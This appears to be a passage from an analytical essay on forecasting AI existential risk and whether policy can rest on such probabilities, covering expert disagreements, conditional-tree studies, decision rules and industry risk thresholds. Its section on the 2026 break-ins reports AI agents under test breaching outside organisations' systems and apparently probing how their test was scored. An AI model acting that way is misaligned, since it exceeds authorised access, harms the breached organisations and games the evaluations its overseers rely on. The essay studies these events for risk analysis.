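The groups also disagreed about how likely AI systems are to develop goals that would lead to human extinction, whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warnings. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that people are hard to wipe out. Concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to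 extinction. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while skeptics wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously.

Near-term events can do little to decide between high and low estimates if people disagree about what those events mean. The study included one longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, so the answer would help show which group forecast growth better. But ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried and four said neither. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

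### Searching for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The interviewer could then ask them to assume the event had happened and name another. Each answer added a branch to a tree that runs from the present to extinction or survival.

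The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters gave probabilities for them. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative to the superforecasters than any of the platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (*p* = 0.025).

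The popular questions were easy to outperform because the platforms' users had not chosen them for their bearing on extinction. Even the best question was only 6.3% as informative as knowing the final answer. That question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, so an informative answer might come only after a disaster. The best question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would restrict people's rights on a large scale, for instance by stopping at least 5% of a country's adult citizens from voting. It was 3.6% as informative as knowing the final answer, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

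The scores came from superforecasters who were relatively skeptical about AI risk. They gave more weight to concrete harms than the experts did, while the experts gave more weight to whether researchers had aligned AI with human goals. A larger trial with both kinds of forecaster would show whether the method can find questions that matter to both. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the question about extinction.

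### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Many skeptics had asked for real-world demonstrations of this kind, so it would be useful to know what people with high and low estimates had each predicted.

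Two questions from the 2023 study come closest to covering the break-ins, but neither clearly does. A yes to the METR question requires that an evaluator conclude that models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown outside a test, and a successful break-in shows only part of that. A yes to the other requires that developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power.

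A similar question from the conditional trees study, with a 2050 deadline, counts hacking as power-seeking. But METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which a skeptic might not call power-seeking. If a developer stops the agents but keeps the model they ran on, a judge could also reasonably decide either way on whether the developer tried to disable the AI.

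Suppose a judge did count the break-ins as a yes on the 2023 version. The concerned group had given this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%, so the result would favour the concerned group's forecast by six to one. But according to the groups' own conditional estimates, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would then be 30% and the skeptics' 0.20%, leaving them almost 30 percentage points apart.

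The study also included a question about cyberattacks, to which the concerned group gave a probability of 20% and the skeptics 10%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only a breach that killed or injured at least 100 people would count. That would exclude a break-in that exposed data or gave agents control of a company's computers but hurt nobody. The question sets therefore cover mass casualties, official findings and developers' reactions better than they cover the unauthorised act itself.

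A simpler question would have been whether a developer would confirm by 2030 that its AI agents had broken into an outside organisation's computers without authorisation. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the break-ins without forecasts on a question like this from before July 2026. A concerned person can now say that the break-ins were predictable, and a skeptic can say that the companies found the problem before it became a catastrophe. Both may be sincere, but each is choosing a probability for the break-ins after learning that they happened.

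## Whether policy can rest on these probabilities

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone can know whether the high or low estimates are closer to the truth. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base those decisions on estimates of existential risk.

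Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to justify the ban to the people who benefit from such models. A forecaster could supply that justification by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or showing a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

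### No similar cases, no theory and no record

Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because extinction would be about ten million times deadlier than the largest attacks in the data,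 and a slight bend in the trend could make the true probability a thousand times lower.

Defenders of forecasting answer that governments often face dangers without close precedents, such as escalation between nuclear powers, and still have to judge which actions would make those dangers worse. Forecasts can also help people follow a confusing situation. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This is evidence that unusual events can sometimes be forecast, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny. They say that suitability for forecasting is a matter of degree, and forecasters can draw on many past invasions but no past AI takeovers.

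A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives another example from 1942, when scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it couldn't. For AI, the unknowns include technological progress and how governments will respond, and no theory predicts either as precisely.

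A model such as Carlsmith's partly meets the demand for an explanation because its premises are explicit, but it doesn't supply the missing theory. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of the whole discussion, also recommends examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers, though neither stating nor examining those assumptions makes the final percentage accurate.

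That leaves the forecasters' own judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so the experts can't all be reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects wouldn't help us choose between them. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

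They also argue that scoring forecasts can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would have the better logarithmic score.

That figure assumes that the two people forecast different events, most of them far more likely than 1%. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 110,000 questions would be enough. If every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Nobody has 1,100 resolved questions about rare AI disasters, so the practical difficulty remains, but the paper is wrong to call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

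Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Someone could accept that principle and still think the risk is high. Past forecasts include large errors in both directions, so they don't settle whether these estimates are too high or too low.

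### Leaving the number unstated

A minister who rejects a safety rule because a catastrophe is "too unlikely" has made a judgement about its probability, even without stating a number. People can also disagree without noticing when they use words instead of numbers, because one person's "negligible" may be 1% and another's one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly give a number themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, and they say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. Their cut-off for optimism would then be around 0.015%.

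titotal accepts that a rough number can carry some information. People who don't know the population of Tanzania do know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. But someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, thinking that a lower figure would sound overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to help them. If so, a government would do better to write down the range it considers credible than to publish a single percentage.

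People can reject the estimates and still support action. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, calls percentages for doom "absolutely unscientific" but wants governments to regulate AI. Doubts about estimating the risk also apply to arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assert in an essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. When a reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

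### What a decision needs

In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, a policy is worth adopting if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, *r* is the share of that risk the policy removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* is the policy's cost. The lowest probability at which the policy pays for itself is therefore:

*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

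Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. The table compares the choices of someone who puts the risk at 0.4% with those of someone who puts it at 3%. These figures are close to the XPT's two medians for extinction.

| Cost of the policy | Lowest probability that justifies it | Choice at 0.4% | Choice at 3% |
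|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.2% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $100 billion | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| $500 billion | 5% | Reject | Reject |

In the first and last rows, the two people can disagree about AI and still vote the same way. More research into the probability would help only in the middle row, or if it might produce an estimate outside the range.

Someone who found 0.4% and 3% equally credible would average them to get 1.7% and adopt the $100 billion policy. Not knowing which estimate is right therefore does not by itself justify doing nothing.

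The loss matters as much as the probability. A loss of $100 trillion is a very low estimate for human extinction. If the loss is ten times larger, both people adopt the $100 billion policy and disagree about the $500 billion one instead. If it is infinite, any policy that lowers the risk at all is worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. A finite loss avoids the problem, but people will disagree about how large it should be.

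The policy's effect may be harder to estimate than either. Suppose the $20 billion policy has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of backfiring and adding a tenth. Its expected effect falls from 10% to 2%, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it rises from 0.2% to 1%, so the two people now disagree about this policy too. If a policy were more likely to backfire than to work, the person more worried about AI would have more reason to oppose it.

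Sarma and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of catastrophe about whether a particular action would change that probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that we can even define a baseline risk without safety measures, because companies already try to make their products do what users want. The Delphi study tried to set such a baseline with its "no new safeguards" condition.

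### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A government may consider everything from 0.4% to 3% credible and have no good reason to average the two ends. Philosophers and economists call a range like this an imprecise probability. The expected costs of the $100 billion policy, including any loss from a catastrophe, are then:

| Choice | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $400 billion | $3,000 billion |
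| Adopt the policy | $460 billion | $2,800 billion |

A cautious government could compare the worst figure in each row and adopt the policy, because its worst figure is $2,800 billion and the worst for doing nothing is $3,000 billion. It could also compare the possible regrets. Adopting the policy might turn out $60 billion worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing might turn out $200 billion worse than adopting it, so the government would again adopt the policy. Under a third rule, it would change course only if the change looked better at every probability in the range. It would then reject the policy, which does not look better at 0.4%.

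Both rules let a single extreme estimate decide how much to spend. The worst-case rule uses only the highest estimate, so if the range included Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, the government should be willing to pay up to $9.9 trillion for the same policy. Under the unanimity rule, the lowest estimate sets the limit, and Yann LeCun's figure of below 0.01% would keep spending under $1 billion. The unanimity rule also favors existing policy. If the policy were already law, the rule would keep it, because repeal looks worse at 3%. When the evidence is poor, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, but someone still has to decide whose estimates are credible enough to include.

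Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to the unanimity rule. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence asked why policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. That would be a demanding test for the decision to leave AI unrestricted.

### Scenarios and triggers

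Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a crisis is plausible, would have serious consequences and takes a lot of preparation. Their advice concerns when AGI will arrive, not the probability of catastrophe, but the approach could apply to both.

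They recommend starting with measures that are useful in many futures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. For security, they would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building the testing capacity too early. They warn that this argument, if stretched, could justify almost any precaution. Rules that come too early can favour large companies over start-ups and deter people from attempting inventions, a loss nobody can measure.

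Governments would also choose observable events that prompt them to reconsider their plans, such as AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But the RAND paper cautions against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without any single one changing policy much, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners can't fully foresee.

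This approach needs less precision than a cost-benefit calculation, but it still relies on judgments of probability. Planners have to decide that an AI takeover is plausible enough to prepare for and that an alien invasion isn't. A trigger that only prompts a review is easy to ignore, so its value depends on whether officials would change course afterwards.

### Official numbers for harm but not for probability

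Lawmakers and AI companies have put numbers on how much harm counts as catastrophic, but generally not on what probability of it they would accept. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

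*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the 12 expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Without a probability, a threshold of 100 deaths does not distinguish a 1-in-10 chance of those deaths from a 1-in-10-million chance.

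The review covered policies from 2025, and companies have since revised some of them. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers still mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. Meta, for example, sets the thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* by how much an AI would contribute to carrying out a threat scenario.

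The European Union comes closer to requiring probabilities. AI companies can comply with part of its AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. But according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the estimates can be qualitative, so a company could presumably write "low". The companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code encourages them to use probability distributions and aggregate forecasts to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk. Where scientific data are lacking, it appeals to the precautionary principle.

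*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that companies state a limit in the form "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". Anterola and colleagues would use expected harm, adapting Murray and colleagues' risk-modelling method. Their cyberattack example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other inputs themselves for illustration. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

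An expected-harm limit would also treat a certain loss of $1 billion the same as a 0.001% chance of losing $100 trillion. A government that considers the second much worse would need a separate limit for extreme outcomes, and the probabilities of those outcomes would be the hardest to estimate.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) defends rough thresholds as a first attempt. He argues that mature risk assessment could take decades, so companies should adopt preliminary commitments now and keep improving them. However, it is hard to tell whether a revision improves a commitment or weakens it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and they argue that an explicit limit on risk would make such changes visible.
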